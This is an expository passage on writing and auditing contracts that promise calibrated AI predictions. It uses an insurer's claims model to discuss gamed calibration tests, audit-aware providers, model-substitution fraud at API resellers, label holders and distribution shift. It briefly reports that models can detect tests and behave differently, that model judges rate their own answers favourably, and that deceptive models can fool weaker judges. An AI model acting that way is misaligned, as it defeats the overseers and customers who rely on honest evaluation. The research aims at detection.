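The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a shorter proof. If the forecaster knew her opponent's strategy, she could be calibrated by announcing the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest permitted value. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in a finite game who has a good reply to every known strategy also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. The proof shows that the forecaster has such a strategy, but not what it is. It also shows that *N*<sup>3</sup> forecasts are enough for an expected error of at most 1/*N*. For an ECE limit of 0.05, that is 8,000 forecasts. The insurer sends 10,000 claims a month, so a provider could in principle have an expected ECE within the limit without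 reading any of them.

The insurer is safer than this suggests, because outcomes arrive months after the predictions, so the provider can't correct its record from one claim to the next. The theorem is a greater practical threat to services with quick feedback, such as a model that predicts which card payments will fail.

### Screening out forecasters who know nothing

Better tests do not remove the problem. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, survey the results that followed theirs. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni studied tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least, say, 95% of the time. He proved that someone who knows only the test can also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever happens. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests with no deadline for passing a forecaster, provided the tests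 use only the forecasts she actually made. Their result still required the test to fail bad forecasters within a finite time, and Eran Shmaya removed that requirement.

Keeping the test secret does not help in this theory, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known ones. Checking more subgroups does not help either. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that one strategy can stay calibrated in the long run on every subsequence in an infinite list.

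Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass. Tests of this type examine the whole forecasting rule, including what it would have predicted on sequences that never occurred. An auditor could put some hypothetical cases to a frozen model, which is harder to do with a human expert. But related tests can take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster, and the parties to a contract need an answer within months.

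Other replies limit what the forecaster can compute or know. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is probably infeasible. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a simple comparison of two experts can identify the informed one within a fixed time. Sending the same claims to two providers could therefore help screen them as well as encourage competition. However, Olszewski and Sandroni found that two ignorant experts can both pass a comparative test.

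A buyer may not need to identify informed experts if it can offer terms that only they would accept. Suppose anyone who has read a claim file will be at least 95% sure of the right decision. The buyer pays $1 for a correct answer and charges $9 for a wrong one. An informed expert expects to gain at least 50 cents, while someone who decides by tossing a coin expects to lose $4. This works because the buyer has ruled out files on which even an expert would be only 50% sure. Moshe Babaioff and colleagues analyse contracts under restrictions of this kind. In *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts*, Olszewski and Marcin Pęski show that a suitable contract can often secure the full value of an expert's advice without revealing whether the expert knew anything.

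The insurer can apply the same idea to its Brier fee. Under the earlier formula, the flat model earned $17,000 a month for repeating one number. The insurer could instead pay only for improvement over the month's average rate:

$$\text{monthly fee} = 133 \times 10{,}000 \times (0.16 - \text{average Brier score})$$

Stating 80% every time gives a score of 0.16. The graded model's provider would still earn about $20,000, the flat model's would earn nothing, and the misleading model's would owe about $20,000. A provider that can't tell the claims apart can't expect to make money if it has to submit all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. The steeper rate is riskier, since chance would typically move the graded model's fee by about $7,000 if the parties labelled 400 claims.

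Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to this contract because the contract doesn't guarantee a reward for forecasting the true probabilities. If nobody could predict the insurer's claims better than by using the average rate, an honest provider would earn nothing. Both sides can find out whether that is likely before they sign by running a pilot on closed claims.

### Truthful calibration measures

A provider that knows the true probabilities may also have a reason to misreport them, because chance makes honest forecasts look slightly miscalibrated. A calibration measure is truthful if such a provider gets the lowest expected error by reporting those probabilities. The Brier score has this property because it is a proper scoring rule, but it measures more than calibration.

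In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found that ECE, smooth calibration error, distance from calibration and U-calibration are all far from truthful when forecasts are made in sequence, with each outcome arriving before the next forecast. Suppose, to adapt their main example to claims, that claims come in threes: one with a 50% chance of being payable, one that is certainly not payable and one that certainly is. An honest forecaster states 50%, 0% and 100%. After 1,000 such groups, the number of payable claims among those marked 50% will typically differ from 500 by about 16, so the forecaster will look slightly miscalibrated.

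A strategic forecaster can avoid even that. If the first claim turns out to be payable, she marks the second at 50%, although she knows it isn't payable. If the first is not payable, she marks the third at 50%, although she knows it is. Exactly half of the claims she marks at 50% are then payable, and her calibration error is zero. Honest reporting would have given her an ECE of about 0.004. To remove that error, she has hidden what she knew about 1,000 claims, which would cost the insurer $30,000 to review.

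Haghtalab and colleagues make smooth calibration error harder to game by calculating it on a random subset of the forecasts. A forecaster who doesn't know which past errors will count can't reliably cancel them. They prove that honest forecasting is then optimal up to a constant factor. The insurer gets some of the same protection if it draws its labelled sample at random after the month ends and withholds outcomes until the provider has finished forecasting.

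Measures that protect customers' decisions are harder to repair. Qiao and Zhao prove that, for forecasts made in sequence, no measure can at once be truthful, limit every customer's regret, and give honest forecasts of fair coin tosses a low error. The conflict arises because a tiny change in a forecast near a threshold can reverse a decision. It largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise, because they then rarely fall exactly where a forecaster could exploit them. For that setting, Qiao and Zhao propose a measure that finds the largest net gap between forecasts and outcomes among forecasts up to any cutoff, and averages it over random subsets of the cases.

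Forecasts judged as a batch are easier to handle, because the forecaster submits all of them before seeing any outcomes. Even then, honest forecasts can get a worse ECE than dishonest ones. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, the true probabilities are all different and lie between one-third and two-thirds. Each honest forecast therefore forms its own group, and the measured ECE is at least 0.33. A forecaster who states 50% every time gets an ECE close to zero. A short fixed scale of confidence values prevents this extreme case, but misreporting can still lower a forecaster's ECE.

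Their alternative, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), is perfectly truthful for a batch of independent outcomes. It divides the forecasts at a random point *q* between 0 and 1, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two totals and averages over all possible values of *q*:

$$\mathrm{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{p_i<q}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{p_i\ge q}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right)\right]$$

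The expected result is the sum of two parts. One compares the forecasts with the true probabilities and is zero for an honest forecaster. The other comes from the randomness of the outcomes and does not depend on the forecasts.

Over 10,000 claims, the misleading model has an expected ATB of about 0.0018, the flat model 0.000016 and the graded model 0.0000145. ATB clearly separates the misleading model from the other two, but the difference between the flat and graded models is far too small to base a payment on. A truthful calibration measure removes the reward for hiding information but adds little reward for revealing it. The insurer would still need the Brier requirement, and should score each month's claims as a separate batch so that a provider can't offset overconfidence in one month with underconfidence in another.

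### Preparing for the audit

If the provider knows which claims the auditor will use, it can adjust the model to them, possibly without knowing the answers. Suppose a model has to get 363 of 400 closed claims right to show that its accuracy is above 88%. A version with a true accuracy of exactly 88% has about a 5% chance of passing, but if the provider could submit 20 such versions with independent results, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The contract should require the provider to name one version in advance, and the insurer should use new claims for each attempt and keep the answers to itself.

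A provider could also run a better model whenever it recognised an audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the ways to hide a substitution, along with replacing the model on a random share of requests and running a compressed copy. An audit is easy to recognise if it comes from a separate account or uses a published question set. The US government's right to run its own benchmarks is therefore less useful if the contractor can identify the benchmark traffic. Models can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it.

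The best defence is to audit ordinary work. The insurer logs every confidence figure on delivery and only later draws a random sample of claims to label, so the provider would have to run the good model on every claim to do well. The sample has to include small claims, or the provider could save money by using a worse model on those. Banks are similarly tempted to skew the risk forecasts that their supervisors check.

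### Audits of which model is answering

Labels take months to arrive, so a customer may want an earlier sign that the provider has switched models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) at three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They used a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to set questions. Eleven endpoints failed, including two sold as GPT-5 whose answers looked like those of a small open model, GLM-4-9B. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. In a controlled trial, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged genuine endpoints in 3% of tests and missed substitutions in 5%.

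An accuracy test could miss the same fraud. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini appeared to be running Qwen2.5-7B. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 43% and GPT-4o mini scores 45%, but on competition mathematics Qwen2.5-7B scores 3% and GPT-4o mini scores 14%. A customer that tested only science questions would have noticed little difference.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to several companies' models through one account. The researchers' classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. At the gateways, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. One gateway also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied. Working from outside the gateways, Lin and colleagues could not establish why a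 gateway's answers differed.

Partial substitution is harder to catch, because most answers are genuine. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers and compare the patterns in its answers with those of known models. When a substitute handled 30% of requests, their method, IRIS, detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. Those figures cover only pairs of models that a pilot had found different enough to separate. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because they ran it with different software or numerical precision. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model. A dishonest gateway could also learn to treat requests for random digits differently, because they look nothing like insurance claims.

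*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids suspicious requests by using ordinary prompts and sending each one only once. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) also use ordinary prompts in *API-TAIL*. They run the advertised model on their own computers and measure how unlikely it would be to produce each answer the provider returned. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the method first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still unusual.

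When a substitute model generated a tenth of the answers, API-TAIL detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, the rank-based test and another established method detected nothing. API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But it almost never detected one deployment of the advertised model's previous release when the answers were long, even when that release generated a quarter of them. Heavily compressed copies of the right model also passed when the answers were short. The auditor needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use the method on a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

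*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based on output alone are often poor at detecting realistic model substitution. Providers can offer stronger evidence by running the model on secure hardware that produces a signed record of the software it loaded. This requires the provider's cooperation, which the customer has to obtain through the contract.

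Quality can also fall without deception. In September 2025 Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that had degraded answers from some Claude models over the previous weeks. One fault sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. The insurer's remedy for poor calibration should therefore not depend on proving intent.

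None of these identity checks measures calibration. A provider could serve the advertised model but worsen its calibration with a new hidden instruction, or replace the model with a better calibrated one. A failed check is most useful to the insurer as a reason to investigate. The contract could require the provider to explain the result within a few days and pay for extra labels, and the insurer could review more claims until the outcomes arrive.

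## Who holds the ground-truth labels

Even if the provider runs the advertised model, the insurer needs a record of the right decision on each claim to prove a breach, so whoever keeps that record can largely decide who pays.

Suppose decisions marked 90% are right 90% of the time, but the insurer records 3% of the right ones as wrong. Measured accuracy falls to 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3%. The provider is in breach if 349 or fewer of 400 labelled decisions are recorded as right. It would average 349.2, so it would fail in about half of all months, compared with 4% if the labels were accurate. If the contract instead charged $200 for each error beyond the promised number, mislabelling 3% of the month's 5,400 right decisions would cost the provider $32,400, which is more than its $20,000 fee.

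Honest mistakes have almost the same effect. If the system is 90% accurate and a reviewer mislabels 3% of claims at random in both directions, measured accuracy falls to 87.6%, because there are nine right decisions to mislabel for every wrong one. A provider that held the labels could hide a fault just as easily. If accuracy fell to 85%, it could still report 90% by marking one in three errors as correct.

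### Choosing a holder

| Holder | Temptation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Record right decisions as wrong to collect a refund | The provider can't see the files |
| Provider | Excuse errors | It needs access to the customer's files, and marks its own work |
| Neutral third party | Save effort, or favour the side more likely to hire it again | Cost, and someone has to check its work |
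| Public record | Little, unless one side can influence the event | It answers few of the questions that customers ask |

A public record is the best source of labels where one exists. It could establish whether a river passed a stated height or a borrower went bankrupt. Even questions about public events need careful wording, as disputes over the settlement of prediction markets show. But no public record establishes whether an insurance claim deserved payment.

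Having the insurer hold the labels costs the least because it already keeps the claim files. Its labels are more credible if they record what it finally did with each claim rather than a separate opinion formed for the audit, because it would then have to pay a claim to label the model's correct refusal as wrong. The provider has no such protection when the model rightly approves a claim. The insurer can refuse that claim, save the payout and earn a refund as well, so the provider has to rely on claimants who complain.

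The provider should therefore have the right to send any decision labelled wrong to a neutral reviewer. In the example above, reviewing all such decisions would cover about 51 of the 400 and cost around $1,500, and about 11 of them would turn out to be correct. The same reviewer could act under the expert-determination clause described earlier.

### Outcomes that arrive late

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical waits for ground-truth labels of days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. In the meantime, companies often monitor the model's inputs and scores. Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. It detected every change in the mix of transactions but missed changes in how transactions related to fraud when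 the transactions themselves looked the same. Another common method, estimating accuracy from the model's own confidences, can't test a promise of calibration because it assumes the model is calibrated.

Real outcomes can arrive too late to be useful. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an alarm based on a mental-health model's errors went off soon after the model began to deteriorate when labels were immediate, but never went off during the simulation when labels were delayed by months or years.

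A delay in labels does less harm if it depends on neither the model's decision nor the right answer. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), measured accuracy is then only out of date. But an insurer controls how fast it settles claims, and it could start with the ones the model got wrong. The fixed test date suggested earlier removes that option, provided most claims have settled by then.

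Too many open cases can also hide miscalibration. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) examined models that predict the time until an event. The more outcomes were still unknown, the better calibrated the models appeared. A standard test rejected the calibration of one model, DeepHit, 33.8% of the time when at most 40% of outcomes were unknown, and less often when more were unknown. The contract could require labels for at least 95% of the sample and have a reviewer decide the claims still open.

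### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some labels never become available. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Medicine has a similar problem, known as verification bias, when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites 1983 work on verification bias.

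The missing cases usually differ from the observed ones. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that Kreditech, a German lender, granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, and that their default rate was 1.7 times that of the customers it had accepted normally. A model that looked calibrated on accepted customers could therefore have been badly wrong about everyone else.

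Retraining on the observed cases can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay but the model accepts only a tenth of them. Everyone it accepts repays, so retraining reinforces its rule, including its mistaken predictions about the other nine-tenths.

The insurer has this problem with refusals. Suppose the model refuses 2,000 claims at 90% confidence and is wrong about 400 of them. If only a quarter of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, the insurer's records show 100 errors and 95% accuracy, when the true figure is 80%.

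One response is to calculate the best and worst cases. If 4,800 of 6,000 decisions have known outcomes and 92% of those are right, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 73.6% to 93.6%. Neither side can prove much with a range that wide. But a reviewer could label a random 200 of the missing 1,200 for $6,000, which would narrow the range to roughly a point either side of the estimate. *Hidden Tails* (2026) takes a similar approach to the risk of large losses, and ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty learning each one would remove per dollar.

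Guessing the missing labels is less reliable. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that inferring how rejected applicants would have behaved did little to improve credit models, whereas correcting the evaluation for the missing cases was much more promising. Insurers can get the missing labels more easily than lenders, because a reviewer can examine a refused claim and decide whether it deserved payment. A lender can get direct evidence only by lending to some applicants the model would reject and accepting the extra defaults. Doctors often can't run that kind of experiment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates for patients whose treatment made it impossible to see whether they would have recovered without it.

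### Decisions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the event it describes and so make itself true or false, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. If the insurer's model marks a claim "refuse at 95%", a reviewer who sees that figure may look harder for a reason to refuse. The label then agrees with the model partly because the model influenced it.

Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because the forecast affects the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. Distancing prevents the outbreak, so a high forecast turns out wrong. A low forecast is also wrong, because the government doesn't act and the outbreak happens. The remedy is to forecast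 the outcome separately for each action, which here means a 100% chance without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The parties can then score only the forecast for the action the government took.

Calibration alone is a poor goal when predictions influence the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions even then, but they can be useless. In one example, an event's true chance is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50% makes it 51%. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, with a squared error of about 0.25. One who always says 0% is off by one percentage point but has a squared error of only 0.01, because the forecast itself makes the event rare.

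If an insurer's contract rewarded lower error, the provider of the claims model would have a financial incentive to steer outcomes. The simplest protection is to have the audit sample labelled by someone who can't see the model's decision, its confidence or how the insurer handled the claim.

### Questions on which experts disagree

Blind labelling doesn't help if competent reviewers disagree. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge whether AI models had answered medical questions correctly. All ten rated the answers to 200 questions, with a reference answer for each. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.61.

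On the other 3,600 questions, two physicians rated each answer, and a third gave an opinion on any question that had an answer the first two hadn't settled. The first two left 2,770 of the 18,000 answers unsettled, and the third settled 2,537 of those. Across the whole study, 2% of answers never got a majority verdict.

That level of disagreement would distort a calibration test. If the physicians made independent errors at the same rate, 84.1% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 8.7% of the time. A model that was right on 90% of questions would then score only 83% against one physician's labels. With two physicians and a third to break ties, it would score 88.3%. The insurer would need about 864 reviews to produce 400 labels this way, which would cost $26,000 instead of $12,000.

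Since some labelling error remains, the parties should set the promised accuracy from a pilot that uses the same labelling procedure as the audits. A steady error rate then lowers both the target and the audit result.

Many disagreements are unimportant. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts directly agreed on 65.2% of 500 answers about cancer patients. Of the cases that went to an arbiter, 39.2% involved equivalent answers, 36.4% differences of no clinical importance, and 8.4% clearly significant disagreements. The parties to a contract can avoid paying for many such disputes by specifying how close an answer has to be, as with the $50 margin suggested earlier for claims payments.

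Agreement also depends on the question. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) reports that agreement among radiologists had a kappa of 0.81 for hiatal hernia but 0.48 for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. An insurer might find that its reviewers agree on whether a policy had lapsed but not on whether a claimant exaggerated. It could promise refunds only for the first kind of decision, or ask the model to forecast how a panel would vote on the second.

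### Securing the sample and the record

Neither side should control the random draw for the audit sample. The parties can agree in advance on a program that picks the claims using a public source of random numbers, such as the first national lottery draw after the month ends.

The sample can be denser in some probability ranges than in others. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which turns police crash reports into data, selected its reference cases by the model's stated probability. This gave it enough cases in the middle of the range, where they are scarce. An insurer could similarly sample more claims from the bands near its 85% threshold, as long as it weights the results when calculating an overall figure.

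The parties also need to show that nobody altered the files. Each evening, both can run the day's log of decisions and confidences through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and exchange the results. Changing a single confidence would change the fingerprint. Before a pilot on closed claims, the insurer can likewise give the provider a fingerprint of its labels, adding a long random string first so that the provider can't work out the labels by trial and error. Alternatively, an escrow agent can hold copies of both files. These measures cost little, but they don't prove that the labels were correct.

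### Paying labellers for careful work

A neutral labeller can still save time by guessing. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem among people paid to compare pairs of AI answers. It models a labeller who pays attention to a certain share of cases and guesses at random on the rest. On three of four real datasets, a manager would have to check 100 to 500 labels per person to tell a careful labeller from a careless one with reasonable reliability. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10 to 50 percent of their output, and the manager's work would still need to be checked by someone else.

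A cheaper method is to give the labeller some cases twice. If careful labellers always repeat their answers, the two labels match with probability

$$\frac{1+\eta}{2}$$

so someone who pays attention to 80% of cases matches 90% of the time. The method detects carelessness but not bias. A reviewer who always sided with the insurer would be perfectly consistent.

A pass-or-fail bonus encourages labellers, like the provider, to do just enough work to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that pay which rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal result faster as the number of checks, *n*, grows. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, compared with 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the pass-or-fail bonus.

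Hidden test cases, or golden questions, are another way to check reviewers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that these questions should look like ordinary work and have answers that are known with certainty, and they suggest using from a few tens to a hundred. In their experiment with 90 online workers, ordinary-looking questions separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones better than questions containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which are easy to spot. The insurer could use old claims that a court has decided. However, because such questions have clear answers, they test a reviewer's attention more than their judgement on difficult claims.

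### Peer prediction

If nobody can establish the truth, the parties can still reward answers that help to predict other people's answers. This is called peer prediction. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's answer *A<sub>t</sub>* before and after seeing another's answer *A<sub>s</sub>*. The second participant's score is

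$$\ln \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln \Pr(A_t)$$

If seeing the answer raises the estimate from 50% to 80%, the score is 0.47. An uninformative answer leaves the estimate unchanged and scores zero. When everyone starts from the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

In experiments, ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when evaluating deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Comparing two models on 37,000 questions with peer prediction took 20 to 80 GPU-hours, while a model judge took 10 to 30 GPU-hours to grade one model.

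Peer prediction scores are relative, which is their main limitation for a calibration contract. They can rank two providers but can't show that decisions marked 90% are right 90% of the time. Collusion is also an unsolved problem, and two models trained on similar data might predict each other's mistakes even without colluding. The insurer could use peer prediction to help choose a provider or to pay its reviewers, but not to prove a breach.

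### Model judges and prediction-powered inference

A model judge could label all 6,000 decisions marked 90% for about $180, at the earlier estimate of three cents a claim. Evidence on the quality of such judges is mixed. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader matched the majority of three physicians 94.5% of the time, while individual physicians matched their colleagues' verdict 92.3% of the time. Part of that difference came from ambiguous cases, so it doesn't show the grader was better.

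*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found large disagreements between leading models grading the same answers by the same criteria. GPT-5 was the most generous of three judges on one set of cases, but scored another set 15 points lower than physicians did. In the German study, the best of nine judges agreed with the physicians' consensus 87.8% of the time and the worst 69.2%.

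Model judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 points more favourably than unrelated models did. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* found no consistent bias of this kind, but a contract should still exclude judges made by the provider. Seven of the nine German judges declined to rate 0.51% of answers or fewer, whereas the typical physician declined about 14% on the hardest questions.

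A judge's errors distort the accuracy figure in a predictable way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. That judge would score a model at 84% if the model was right 90% of the time, and at 78% if it was right 80% of the time.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the figure with a small set of human labels. The version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is

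$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where *p̂* is the share of answers the judge accepts and *m* is the number of answers that humans also label. For each of those, *Ŷ* is the judge's label and *Y* is the human's. If the judge reports 84% overall, and its labels on the shared cases average six points below the humans', the corrected figure is 90%. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, each extra case that the judge labels then reduces the noise without adding bias.

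The benefit depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose humans label 400 of the 6,000 decisions. With a judge that accepts 97% of right decisions and 15% of wrong ones, the corrected figure is as precise as one from about 735 human labels, which saves the insurer $10,000. With the weaker judge above, it is only as precise as one from about 290 human labels, so the parties would do better without the judge. A judge has to beat a rule that marks every decision right, which would be correct 90% of the time.

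*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for its software, but a contract needs far more to detect a five-point gap. The humans must also label a random sample, and someone still has to hold their labels, though for 400 claims instead of 6,000.

### Privacy and reuse of the labels

The provider wants to keep the labels, because 400 of them cost $12,000 to produce and it could use them to improve its model. The insurer may not want its claims history to help a competitor that uses the same provider. The insurer also has duties to its claimants, whose files can contain medical records.

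Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a provider that handles personal data on the insurer's behalf may use it only as the insurer instructs. If the provider trains a model on the files for its own purposes, it becomes legally responsible for that use and needs its own justification, which is harder to find for health data.

The provider can check the insurer's arithmetic and recalibrate the model without the claim files, using only each claim's number, the model's stated confidence and whether the decision was right. The insurer could share these three columns after each month's scoring and charge separately for any right to train on the claims. It should hold back some labelled claims for testing new versions of the model.

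The provider needs to see the evidence to challenge a label. The contract can let the provider's reviewer read the disputed file on the insurer's system without taking a copy. The insurer should also keep the files in the audit sample until the deadline for challenges has passed, even if it would normally delete them sooner.

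## Distribution shift and who bears its risk

The promise can fail because the claims have changed, even if the provider leaves its model alone and the insurer labels every claim correctly. Statisticians call a difference between the cases used for testing and those seen in use a distribution shift. The kind of shift determines whether anyone can detect it early, whether a simple correction will fix it, and who should pay.

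### Changes in mix, base rate and meaning

Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. In an earlier example, decisions marked 90% were right 94% of the time on motor claims and 78% of the time on flood claims. Three-quarters of the claims were motor claims, so these decisions were right 90% of the time overall. If a wet winter raises the flood share to half, they will be right only 86% of the time. A model that was calibrated on each type of claim would stay calibrated when the mix changed.

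The base rate, or how common an outcome is, can also change. Suppose a model gives each claim a fraud score, and the scores are calibrated when 10% of claims are fraudulent. Among 10,000 claims, it scores 200 at 50%, and 100 of those are fraudulent. The fraud rate then rises to 20%, but the model is unchanged, and fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before. Another 10,000 claims would include twice as many fraudulent claims and a ninth fewer honest ones, so the model would score 200 fraudulent claims and about 89 honest ones at 50%. A claim scored at 50% is therefore now 69% likely to be fraudulent.

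The correction multiplies the odds of each score by the change in the odds of fraud overall:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Here *p* is the original score and π is the base rate. The multiplier in this case is 2.25, which turns a score of 10% into 20% and a score of 80% into 90%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the same formula in logarithms. The correction leaves the claims in the same order, so a ranking measure such as AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem.

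The most troublesome shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome. For example, a court might rule that a flood exclusion is void, so that claims the model rightly refused last month are payable this month, even though the claim files look the same as before.

### Calibration drift in hospitals

Hospitals have used risk models for long enough to show how calibration changes over time. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but all of them overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and neural network.

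A falling base rate was a large part of the cause. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. By the formula above, that fall alone would mean that patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a true risk of about 16.5%. The relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes also changed, which affected each type of model differently.

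Van Calster and colleagues also describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Surgeons were operating on older patients, whose predicted risk was higher, but survival was improving. Monitoring only the patients' characteristics would have suggested that deaths were about to rise.

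Moving a model to another hospital can have a similar effect. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model at a new site, where it still ranked patients well, with an AUROC near 0.90. But there were only 61% as many cases as the model predicted. Its calibration slope was 0.304 instead of the ideal 1, so its predicted risks were much too extreme.

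A well-known commercial case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a hospital software supplier. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration. At the alert threshold studied, it flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

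Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the gap does not measure distribution shift alone. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. If a contract had promised that level of accuracy, Epic might have met it under its own definition while the hospital saw a much worse result.

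A later version allows each hospital to tune the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems that had each tuned it this way. The AUROC improved to between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the systems, and between 13% and 26% of the patients above those thresholds had sepsis. A warranty based on one score would therefore have meant something different at each system, even after local tuning.

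### Language models on new subjects and later data

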